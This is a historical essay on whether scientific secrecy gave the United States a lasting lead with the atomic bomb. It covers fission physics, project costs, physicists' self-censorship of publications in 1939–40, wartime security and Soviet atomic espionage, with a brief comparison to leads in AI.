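# Does scientific secrecy give a lasting military advantage? The atomic bomb, Soviet espionage and the lead in AI

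## What an atomic bomb required, and which parts could be kept secret

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves of the Army. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union, which had agents inside the project, tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. Until then, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government tried to stop the knowledge behind them from spreading. Historians still argue about how much that effort achieved, and governments and companies that are ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem.

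Building an atomic bomb took some physics, a great many drawings, a lot of practical skill and several very large factories, and some of these were easier to hide than others. There was no single formula for a spy to steal or a government to protect, although politicians and the public in the late 1940s tended to speak of "the secret" of the bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, calls that idea somewhat totemic.

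### The physics in outline

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium broke into much lighter elements when neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, struck it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, physicists in exile from Nazi rule, worked out that the nucleus was splitting in two and a little of its mass was turning into energy. Frisch named the process fission.

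A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. But according to the Department of Energy's online history of the Manhattan Project, each uranium-235 nucleus that splits also releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If on average more than one of them does, the number of fissions grows with every round. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts the growth needed to get from one nucleus to a useful amount of material at more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 70 doublings. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady and draw off heat, while in a bomb it grows rapidly. Both need enough material in one place, called a critical mass, or too many neutrons escape to sustain the reaction.

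Getting that material was the hard part. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and more than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and they are chemically identical. Engineers therefore have to separate them by their slight difference in weight, a process called enrichment. Each step separates them only slightly, so it must be repeated an enormous number of times. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, one machine of the kind used in laboratories in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to produce a single gram of uranium-235.

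A bomb could also be made with plutonium instead of enriched uranium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium, an element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley identified in early 1941. Plutonium also sustains a chain reaction, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium around it. Seaborg's finding suggested that this route would be cheaper, and Ord estimates that the enriched-uranium route cost the project about three times as much and produced fewer weapons. Enriched uranium and plutonium are both called fissile material.

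Using plutonium brought that saving but made the bomb much harder to design. A uranium bomb could work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. But plutonium from a reactor also contains the isotope plutonium-240, which would start the reaction too early and melt the pieces before they met. The project gave up on a plutonium gun on July 17, 1944, according to the Department of Energy. The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core squeeze it. Implosion "looked like a long shot" at the time, but Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around it within weeks. The July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb used implosion, while the Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun.

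### Four things a rival might lack

A government that wanted a bomb in 1945 could be short of basic scientific knowledge, design information, tacit knowledge, or materials and plant.

Basic scientific knowledge means facts about nature that any competent laboratory can find for itself. Groves used the phrase in his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), the official public account of the Manhattan Project, and included such knowledge in what the public could have. This gave away less than it might seem. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment and reactors well before Hiroshima. Ord notes that once news of fission was out, three physicists or teams independently arrived at the idea of a chain reaction within about a week.

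Still, capable scientists may be slow to find a fact, so learning even basic physics from others could save months for a rival that had missed something. In May 1941, Gosling writes, a committee of leading American scientists was still discussing a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons. A chain reaction using slow neutrons might not get far before the metal blew itself apart. A British report that reached Washington in July set out the case for fast neutrons.

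The most valuable fact of this sort may have been that a bomb was feasible at all. Ord compares the position of a wartime government to an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. A state could commit huge sums, find that the project needed more, and end up with nothing. The United States removed much of that risk for every state that came later when it showed at Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

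Design information is the written or drawn detail of a particular device or plant that works. It includes drawings of the plants as well as the bomb, and far more of the plant drawings mattered. According to Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, Groves did not think the bomb designs were the important part, and by late 1945 some well-informed people thought the government could safely declassify even implosion. These views probably undervalue the bomb designs a little. Wellerstein also reports that Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist of the German wartime project, was still saying publicly in 1947 that plutonium would work in a gun-type bomb. Los Alamos had learned three years earlier that it would not, and had to abandon a whole line of work.

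Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not carry. Official accounts of the project left out the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the huge plants, which Wellerstein calls "the really hard stuff." Engineers could write some of this down, and it then became design information like any other. The rest stayed with the people who had started up a plant, watched it fail and got it going again. A spy could not have obtained that knowledge by photographing documents, though security officers could still limit whom those people talked to.

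Materials and plant are the uranium ore, the very pure graphite, the factories and the fissile material they produce. A spy cannot steal a factory, but secrecy does little to stop other states from having one, because a state with enough money, labour and ore can build its own. Wellerstein (2025) writes in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* that the output of fissile material set the schedule of the bombings, and that officials kept production rates among the most closely held nuclear information for decades afterwards, since anyone who had them could estimate the size of the American stockpile. These figures would have shown a rival how strong or weak the United States was, but would not have helped it build anything.

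### Where the money went

The project's spending is a rough guide to how much of the effort each of these took. The figures below, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, run through the end of 1945.

| Item | Purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
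| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and others | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work at other sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the reactors | 27 | 1% |

Ord gives slightly different shares, with about 60% for Oak Ridge, 20% for Hanford, and still 4% each for Los Alamos and research. He adds $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on bombers and training. Brookings appears to state that sum in 1996 dollars. If so, it was less than a tenth as much in wartime dollars, and the shares in the table are more accurate. By either count, roughly four-fifths of the money went on plants for making fissile material, and nearly three-quarters of all spending went on building and equipping sites rather than running them. At its peak in June 1944,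 the project employed about 125,000 people, close to one American in a thousand.

Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein applies this to Germany, whose physicists were wrong on several points but not hopelessly behind. The German project never came close to industrial production, and he thinks that mattered much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

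The 4% for Los Alamos does not measure the value of the knowledge developed there. Ord divides the work into "insight", where a few very able people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where more money and labour bring steady progress. Scientists cost little to hire, but it was almost impossible to find more of them. By one estimate he cites, between 6,000 and 10,000 worked on the bomb, and no country could have added many first-rate ones before the war ended. He doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without three particular people. Wellerstein puts more weight on resources, which he thinks are mostly what a country needs to get some kind of bomb, while cleverness gets it a better one.

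Information could also reduce the cost of the factories. The Americans did not know which method of enrichment would work, so they pursued several at once. They also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors, then hardly used the heavy water during the war. A rival that knew these results could skip the plants that had proved unnecessary, but it would still have to build the others, which accounted for most of the cost.

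### Denial and delay

Whether secrecy worked depends on its purpose. In replies to readers beneath *Why spy?*, Wellerstein separates two aims that people in the 1940s often treated as one. Denial means keeping the weapon from a rival permanently, while delay means making the rival spend more and wait longer to get it.

Many scientists judged secrecy by whether it could stop other countries from building a bomb. They argued that the only secret had been that a bomb would work, and that everyone knew this after Hiroshima. Any physicist, they said, could discover the rest by studying nature. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, made a similar case to a congressional committee after the war. Time magazine reported him as saying that secrecy would not save the United States, because Britain and the Soviet Union had already announced atomic programmes, and France, Switzerland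 and Sweden had the skills too. This reasoning holds if the goal is a permanent American monopoly and if technology follows more or less directly from scientific facts. The scientists also had an interest in arguing that the secrets were worth little, since they were resisting calls for tighter control of their work.

Groves disagreed. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, a general like him would have granted that anyone could discover the science. But he would have argued that the project had also produced many inventive tricks and much industrial know-how, that another country would find these laborious to reinvent, and that handing them over on paper would speed up its work. Making a bomb harder to build might deter some governments altogether. Secrecy delayed the others, and Groves thought that delay valuable in itself.

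Wellerstein finds something in both positions, but they need different evidence, and much of the later quarrel comes from treating evidence about one as an answer to the other. The Soviet test of August 1949 shows that denial failed, but not whether delay did. That depends on when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb if the Americans had published everything, or if no spy had got through, and nobody can observe either case. This makes the delay argument more reasonable but also rather too easy to defend, because one can almost always imagine an earlier date for the Soviet bomb. Anyone who defends secrecy on these grounds ought to say roughly how much time it gained and what the government did with that time.

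A monopoly here means the period when only one state has a weapon. The American monopoly, which Gosling calls "shortlived", lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. A lead is the time between one side reaching a capability and a rival reaching it, so it can outlast a monopoly. The American lead over Britain, for example, lasted until 1952. A decisive advantage is a superiority large enough for a state to impose its will on rivals or stop them from catching up.

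Claims made for the bomb did not always distinguish between its value in winning the war and the value of a lead afterwards. On April 23, 1945, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) predicted that the bomb would be "a decisive factor" in winning the war, and that the country would be much safer afterwards if it "continues to lead". The first prediction concerned an enemy that had no bomb and was already losing. Whether a lead of a few years would give the United States any leverage over the Soviet Union was a separate question, because a state can be ahead for a long time without being able to do much with its lead.

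The questions, then, are how long the secrets held, what advantage the lead gave while it lasted, and how much of this applies to AI. Ord, who wrote his history partly with AI in mind, advises caution about the comparison and offers the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He expects companies to play a larger part this time, without a world war driving them. Another difference is that nobody could copy the output of Oak Ridge or Hanford, so a rival had to build its own plants. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file and has the computers to run it has the finished product.

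## 1939 to 1941: physicists try to stop publishing

Physicists began keeping the science of the bomb secret well before the US Army became involved. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy and was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, said in remarks published in 1955 that secrecy "was not started by generals". He thought the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was mostly responsible. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of whether the US government could classify AI research, quotes Fermi's remarks.

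### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, the splitting of a nucleus in two. The next year he filed a British patent on the chain reaction, and he persuaded the government to keep it secret by warning of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and much of the patent was wrong.

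It is unclear what Szilard wanted from the patent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea, since a scientist then had no other way to do so. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for research, because technical and security staff would have to see a secret military patent. Grace conducted the interview for a study of Szilard that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published in 2015. MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015), concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. But when news of fission arrived in January 1939, Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and was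 better prepared for it than anyone else.

He had also proposed a wider scheme in 1935, in a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists disliked the idea of secret science and suspected that Szilard was after money from his patents. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

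### The appeal to Joliot-Curie

In early 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, and nobody yet knew how many it released. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team he believed was working on this, saying he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases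 neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and he and his friends appealed to the Paris group again. On March 31 the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

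The plan came fairly close to working. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, and a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results, though he apparently did not send it right away.

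Bohr did this against his own inclinations. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought it hardly possible to keep important results from military experts when the subject was already public. According to Ord, Bohr also objected to secrecy on principle, because he believed science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes if the world was to progress. Ord contrasts him with Fermi and Joliot-Curie, who he thinks had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. Evidence that secrecy delayed a rival would not have answered Bohr's objection, since he was concerned with what secrecy would do to science and to relations between countries even if it worked.

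Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he shared some of Bohr's belief in an international fellowship of scientists. His team also had practical reasons. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also thought privately circulated copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

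A mistaken press report may have been the deciding factor in the French refusal. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that the Carnegie group had already found what the French found. In fact that group had seen a few neutrons that came out seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". The *Smyth Report* instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, presumably the Carnegie group's account of the same work.

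On April 22, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The German authorities held a secret meeting on fission on April 29.

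Weart says the French publication set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. MIRI's conclusion that it caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes seems too strong, because Weart's claim is only about energy research and all three countries had physicists who could have made the measurement later.

How much later is hard to say. The idea of a chain reaction could not have stayed secret, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of it separately within about a week. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens write in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, although most physicists expected the next generation to build it. The number of neutrons released by each fission was less obvious. Measuring it took ingenuity and a strong neutron source, and according to Weart only the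 teams in Paris and at Columbia were trying to do so in early 1939. If both had kept quiet, the number might have stayed secret for some months, and the letters to governments would probably have come later and sounded less urgent.

### The journal review of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, to do something about secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral told the physicists that they could censor themselves if they wished, but that the government would not do it for them.

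In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a long paper in which he calculated how a reactor would behave and concluded that one could probably work. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, devised the system that finally worked. In the spring of 1940 he proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, a body of scientists, and began writing to journal editors. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them among the members of a uranium subcommittee and told the editors whether to print them. Physicists whose papers were withheld could expect to publish them after the danger had passed, with the original date attached. Weart says that the government took no part, although the *Smyth Report*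 lists Briggs, a government official, among the subcommittee's members. Nobody was legally required to comply.

Within weeks Breit's group controlled American publication on fission. The collapse of France at the time helped. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

### Whether the graphite secret cost Germany a reactor

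Graphite is the usual example of secrecy that worked. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. Then George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request, and Fermi gave way.

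In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured the same quantity and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist's history of classification, which says that German efforts "might have been significantly different" if German physicists had known the American figure.

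*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects the usual account of a German blunder. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure is better for a reactor. Bothe got 9.2 for his graphite and, after allowing for impurities, about 7.5 for carbon itself. One of his colleagues had put the highest workable value at 7.8. Anderson and Fermi had got 3.0 for carbon, but Park and colleagues think experimental error made that figure too low, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Both sides used a wrong value for carbon's scattering of neutrons. In January 1941, both also burned graphite to measure its impurities and failed to account for the boron, a strong neutron absorber, that had escaped in the burning.

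The difference was in the graphite. Bothe's sample, from Siemens, had about two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the kinds Fermi's group tested, according to the corrected figures of Park and colleagues. Even the Americans nearly gave up on graphite. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned of unusually pure petroleum coke from a Pennsylvania company, then used the highest wartime priority to get enough graphite from it. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind.

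The American figure would still have been useful in Germany. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns on theoretical grounds, so a matching measurement by Fermi would have strongly suggested that Bothe's sample was at fault. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, and German secrecy may have been partly to blame, since the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them. The army's own review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron but still ruled out graphite, on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

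That judgment may have been too pessimistic. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. The Americans, however, wanted 250 tons for their first reactor. According to Ord, the result was also not entirely secret, because Soviet physicists correctly worked out how well graphite moderates neutrons and published it in the *Physical Review* in 1940. Nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would surely have found more readers, and the Germans might then have begun looking for purer graphite a year or more before the army's review, though it is much less likely that they would have had a working reactor.

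Grace reaches a similar conclusion about Szilard's campaign as a whole. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) interprets Grace's study as crediting him with "at best limited or ambiguous success". MIRI's own summary is slightly more favorable, stating that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

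Szilard's withheld paper may have mattered more than the graphite figure, though it gets less attention. In July 1939 he worked out that a reactor works best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator. German physicists mostly tried less efficient alternating layers. They first built a lattice in February 1945 and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures and concluded in 1940 that these would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put a reactor out of reach. They did not correct this until 1943. If Szilard's calculations had appeared in 1940, both groups might have found the better arrangement years earlier.

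### Plutonium and the papers nobody used

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a short paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. In it he predicted that reactors would make the element later named plutonium, and that it should undergo fission. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but Szilard saw that it offered an easier way to make a bomb and persuaded him to delay publication.

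German physicists had the same idea by July, and the British had it by the end of the year, when Cockcroft recommended looking into plutonium. So withholding Turner's paper gained at most a couple of months against Germany, whose physicists in any case had no neutron source strong enough to make detectable plutonium. But Soviet physicists missed the idea until their spies supplied it in 1943.

The *Physical Review* had already published part of the chemistry on June 15, 1940, in a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with bombs. Physicists who had, some as far away as Britain, protested, and this helped Breit get his review accepted.

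Soviet physicists recognized the paper's importance only three years later, so the protesters need not have worried much about Moscow. The German idea came within weeks of the paper, which may have prompted it, but Ord finds no sign that any country that still lacked the discovery learned of it from the journal. McMillan and Abelson reported a fact about uranium without explaining its use. Turner had explained the use, so his paper would have been far more valuable to a reader who had not thought of plutonium.

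### What the gaps in the journals gave away

Missing papers could also reveal secret work. Ord, following Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, writes that Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on one, because the names of prominent scientists were disappearing from the journals.

The better-documented case is that of Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. In 1942 he searched foreign journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

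The later date is more convincing. Breit's review took hold only in June 1940, so a reader that year would have had only a few months of reduced publication to judge from. In February 1941 Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the Soviet defence commissar to urge work on uranium for military use. Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relies on recent studies, "most of them published abroad", and does not mention missing papers or an American project, either of which would have strengthened his case. Some Soviet physicists may have noticed something in 1940. But Flerov's two years of silence, counted back from 1942, also begin in 1940, and later writers may have confused when the silence began with when it was noticed.

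Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this away. Breit's subcommittee did let harmless papers through, which might have made publication look normal. But so many American physicists went into war work that, according to the *Smyth Report*, the subcommittee almost stopped receiving papers. Journals would therefore have published little on fission even without censorship.

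Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but it hardly mattered by then. In Grace's interview, Wellerstein describes how control passed gradually between 1939 and 1943 from individual physicists to the journals, then to civilian science agencies in the government and finally to the army. He thinks the most important result of Szilard's campaign was that it got physicists used to the idea of secrecy and gave the government a working system to take over. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, and even the army's planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

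## 1941 to 1945: wartime security and what Soviet agents obtained

The army protected secrets with fences, guards and investigators instead of letters to journal editors. Its main rule was compartmentalisation, which meant that workers were told only what their own tasks required. Carr, a Los Alamos historian, explains in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) that the laboratory applied this rule strictly to technicians and machinists. Members of the scientific staff had wider access, and some attended meetings that covered every division's work.

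Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, described Los Alamos to a Soviet contact in October 1944. The site was surrounded by wire and guard posts, censors read the mail, and nobody could travel more than 75 miles without special permission. His description survives because Vassiliev, a Russian journalist, copied it from the Soviet secret service's files in the 1990s. *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* contains his notes.

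Officials also checked employees' backgrounds. In April 1942 a communist friend of Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project at Columbia University, was thinking of applying for a job, and Hiskey warned that the FBI investigated everyone thoroughly. Hiskey had got a job on the project even though he had been an active communist himself.

Press censorship was voluntary. In 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to avoid the subject of atomic energy, and most did. One exception was the *Cleveland Press*, which printed an article about Los Alamos headed "Forbidden City" in March 1944. *Document list*, an online index of Manhattan Project papers, labels the article a major leak.

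Small leaks were common. The project's own security history, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

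Groves's officers opened letters and listened to telephone calls, but Wellerstein points out that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. They did better in Berkeley and Chicago. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) that counterintelligence officers cared less about convictions than about stopping the loss of secrets, so they removed people on suspicion. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, was removed from the project after the FBI overheard him offering to help the Soviet Union. After agents saw Hiskey, who had moved to Chicago, meeting a Soviet military intelligence officer, the army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Soviet civilian intelligence apparently did not know this, and in August 1945 Moscow was still complaining about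 its New York officers' "inexcusable delay" in recruiting him.

### Germany and Japan

The project's first aim was to keep the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, part of the Department of Energy's online history, concludes that it succeeded because no German or Japanese spy got inside the project, although rumours reached both countries.

There is fairly good evidence about what Germany knew. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a memo that J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, sent to the White House in February 1945. German intelligence had just radioed some technical questions to an agent in America, without knowing that the FBI controlled him. It asked where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people working with uranium. Whoever wrote the questions did not ask about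 enrichment, and seems to have known nothing about the large graphite reactors that the Americans were by then running at Hanford.

Six months later, British officers told ten captured German scientists about Hiroshima and secretly recorded what they said. Heisenberg at first thought the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. Wellerstein adds that some of the others hardly spoke, and that German intelligence officers may have known things they never passed on to scientists.

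Germany was a weak test of the system, however. The FBI had made the German network's radio operator a double agent almost as soon as he arrived in the United States, so it read and edited what the network sent home. The German physicists also believed they were ahead of everyone else, which gave them little reason to ask what the Americans were doing. They even overlooked the absence of fission papers from the journals, which had alerted Flerov, and Otto Hahn remarked on it only after his capture.

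### Why the Soviet Union got in

Soviet spies were a low priority for American counterintelligence, ranking fourth by Haynes's account, behind the Germans, the Japanese and the Italians. The army and the FBI also coordinated poorly. The army did not tell the FBI about the Manhattan Project, and the FBI took a couple of years to find out. In 1944 army and FBI agents separately followed Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, to lunch with a Soviet diplomat and ran into each other at the restaurant door.

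The people who helped Moscow were mostly volunteers who believed in communism or at least in the Soviet Union. While on leave in New York, Hall approached a Soviet film distributor, which sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. According to an account the journalist wrote within days of their conversation, Hall said that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon, and that it should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. Wellerstein is suspicious of the similar explanation Hall gave in the 1990s, which he thinks was easier to give in 1997 than in 1944. But the journalist's account shows that Hall did not invent this motive in old age, though vanity may also have played a part.

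Few of the Soviet agents wanted money. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, turned down $1,000 in February 1945. The Soviet service dismissed as unreliable the one physicist who seemed to care mainly about payment. Investigators looking for debts or unexplained cash would therefore have missed the most valuable agents.

The Soviet Union was an ally, and America was openly sending it weapons, machinery and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. According to Ord, Soviet officials nicknamed the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease supplies. The United States even granted a Soviet request for a kilogram of uranium, but deliberately sent impure metal. Some people at Los Alamos thought it wrong to keep the project secret from an ally. Early in 1945 Hall's room-mate, another young physicist, said he would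 tell the Soviets about it if he could. When Hall hinted that he had already done something similar, the room-mate withdrew the remark and soon moved out. Hall was confident that the room-mate would not report him, and he was not arrested.

Britain was probably the biggest weakness in the project's security. Under Anglo-American agreements, American reports went to British laboratories, where American officers could not control who read them. In a plan of November 1944, Soviet officials complained that most of Moscow's information about the American project was coming from London instead of New York. British scientists also joined the project in the United States, including Fuchs, who had been an open communist as a student in Germany.

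Soviet intelligence already had networks in place. It had recruited at Cambridge, where one former student's estimate implies that about 150 people belonged to communist cells, and it had been collecting American industrial secrets since the 1930s. But Stalin's purges had removed so many officers that, according to Haynes, only one experienced officer was left in the United States by early 1941. The two rival Soviet services, the civilian one later known as the KGB and military intelligence (GRU), also often pursued the same people without telling each other.

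OSTI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept every Soviet agent out, given how many sympathisers there were. That seems right for the project as a whole, but less obviously so for Fuchs, whose communist past the British could have found.

### What each source could see

Most of what is known comes from wartime cables between Moscow and its officers abroad, which the American Venona programme decoded, and from Vassiliev's notes on Soviet files. According to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, the notes run to 1,115 handwritten pages, and his access to the files was restricted, so something missing from his notes may still be in the archive. Hardly anything has come out of the GRU's files, so the dates for its agents are much less certain.

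John Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the British minister whose committee oversaw early atomic research, so he could see the MAUD report of July 1941, in which a British scientific committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Ord and OSTI both date his first information to September 1941, although OSTI treats him only as the likely source, and Cairncross later denied being the source. According to a KGB summary of August 1945, his first materials arrived at the end of 1941. Both dates may be right if a short message preceded the documents. The same summary credits his papers with providing the starting point for Soviet atomic work.

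In August 1943 the KGB called **Engelbert Broda**, an Austrian scientist in Cambridge, its main source on both the British and the American work. From January 1942 he assisted Hans Halban, a former member of Joliot-Curie's team who was working on reactors for the British. Broda read the bulletins the Americans sent to the laboratory. A report he had volunteered left London for Moscow in January 1943, and he began meeting a Soviet officer that month. In March 1944 he supplied an American design for an experimental reactor, and by that September he had handed over every American report in the laboratory's latest batch.

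**Klaus Fuchs** saw more of the whole project than any other known spy. OSTI dates his recruitment to late 1941, Haynes to 1943, and a KGB letter of January 1944, written when the GRU was handing him over, to August 1941. He worked first on the British programme and from late 1943 in New York, where he helped design the gaseous diffusion plant, one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. By March 1944 he had delivered his own research and another 50 pages of material. He also complained that the Americans were withholding information from him, so compartmentalisation was having some effect.

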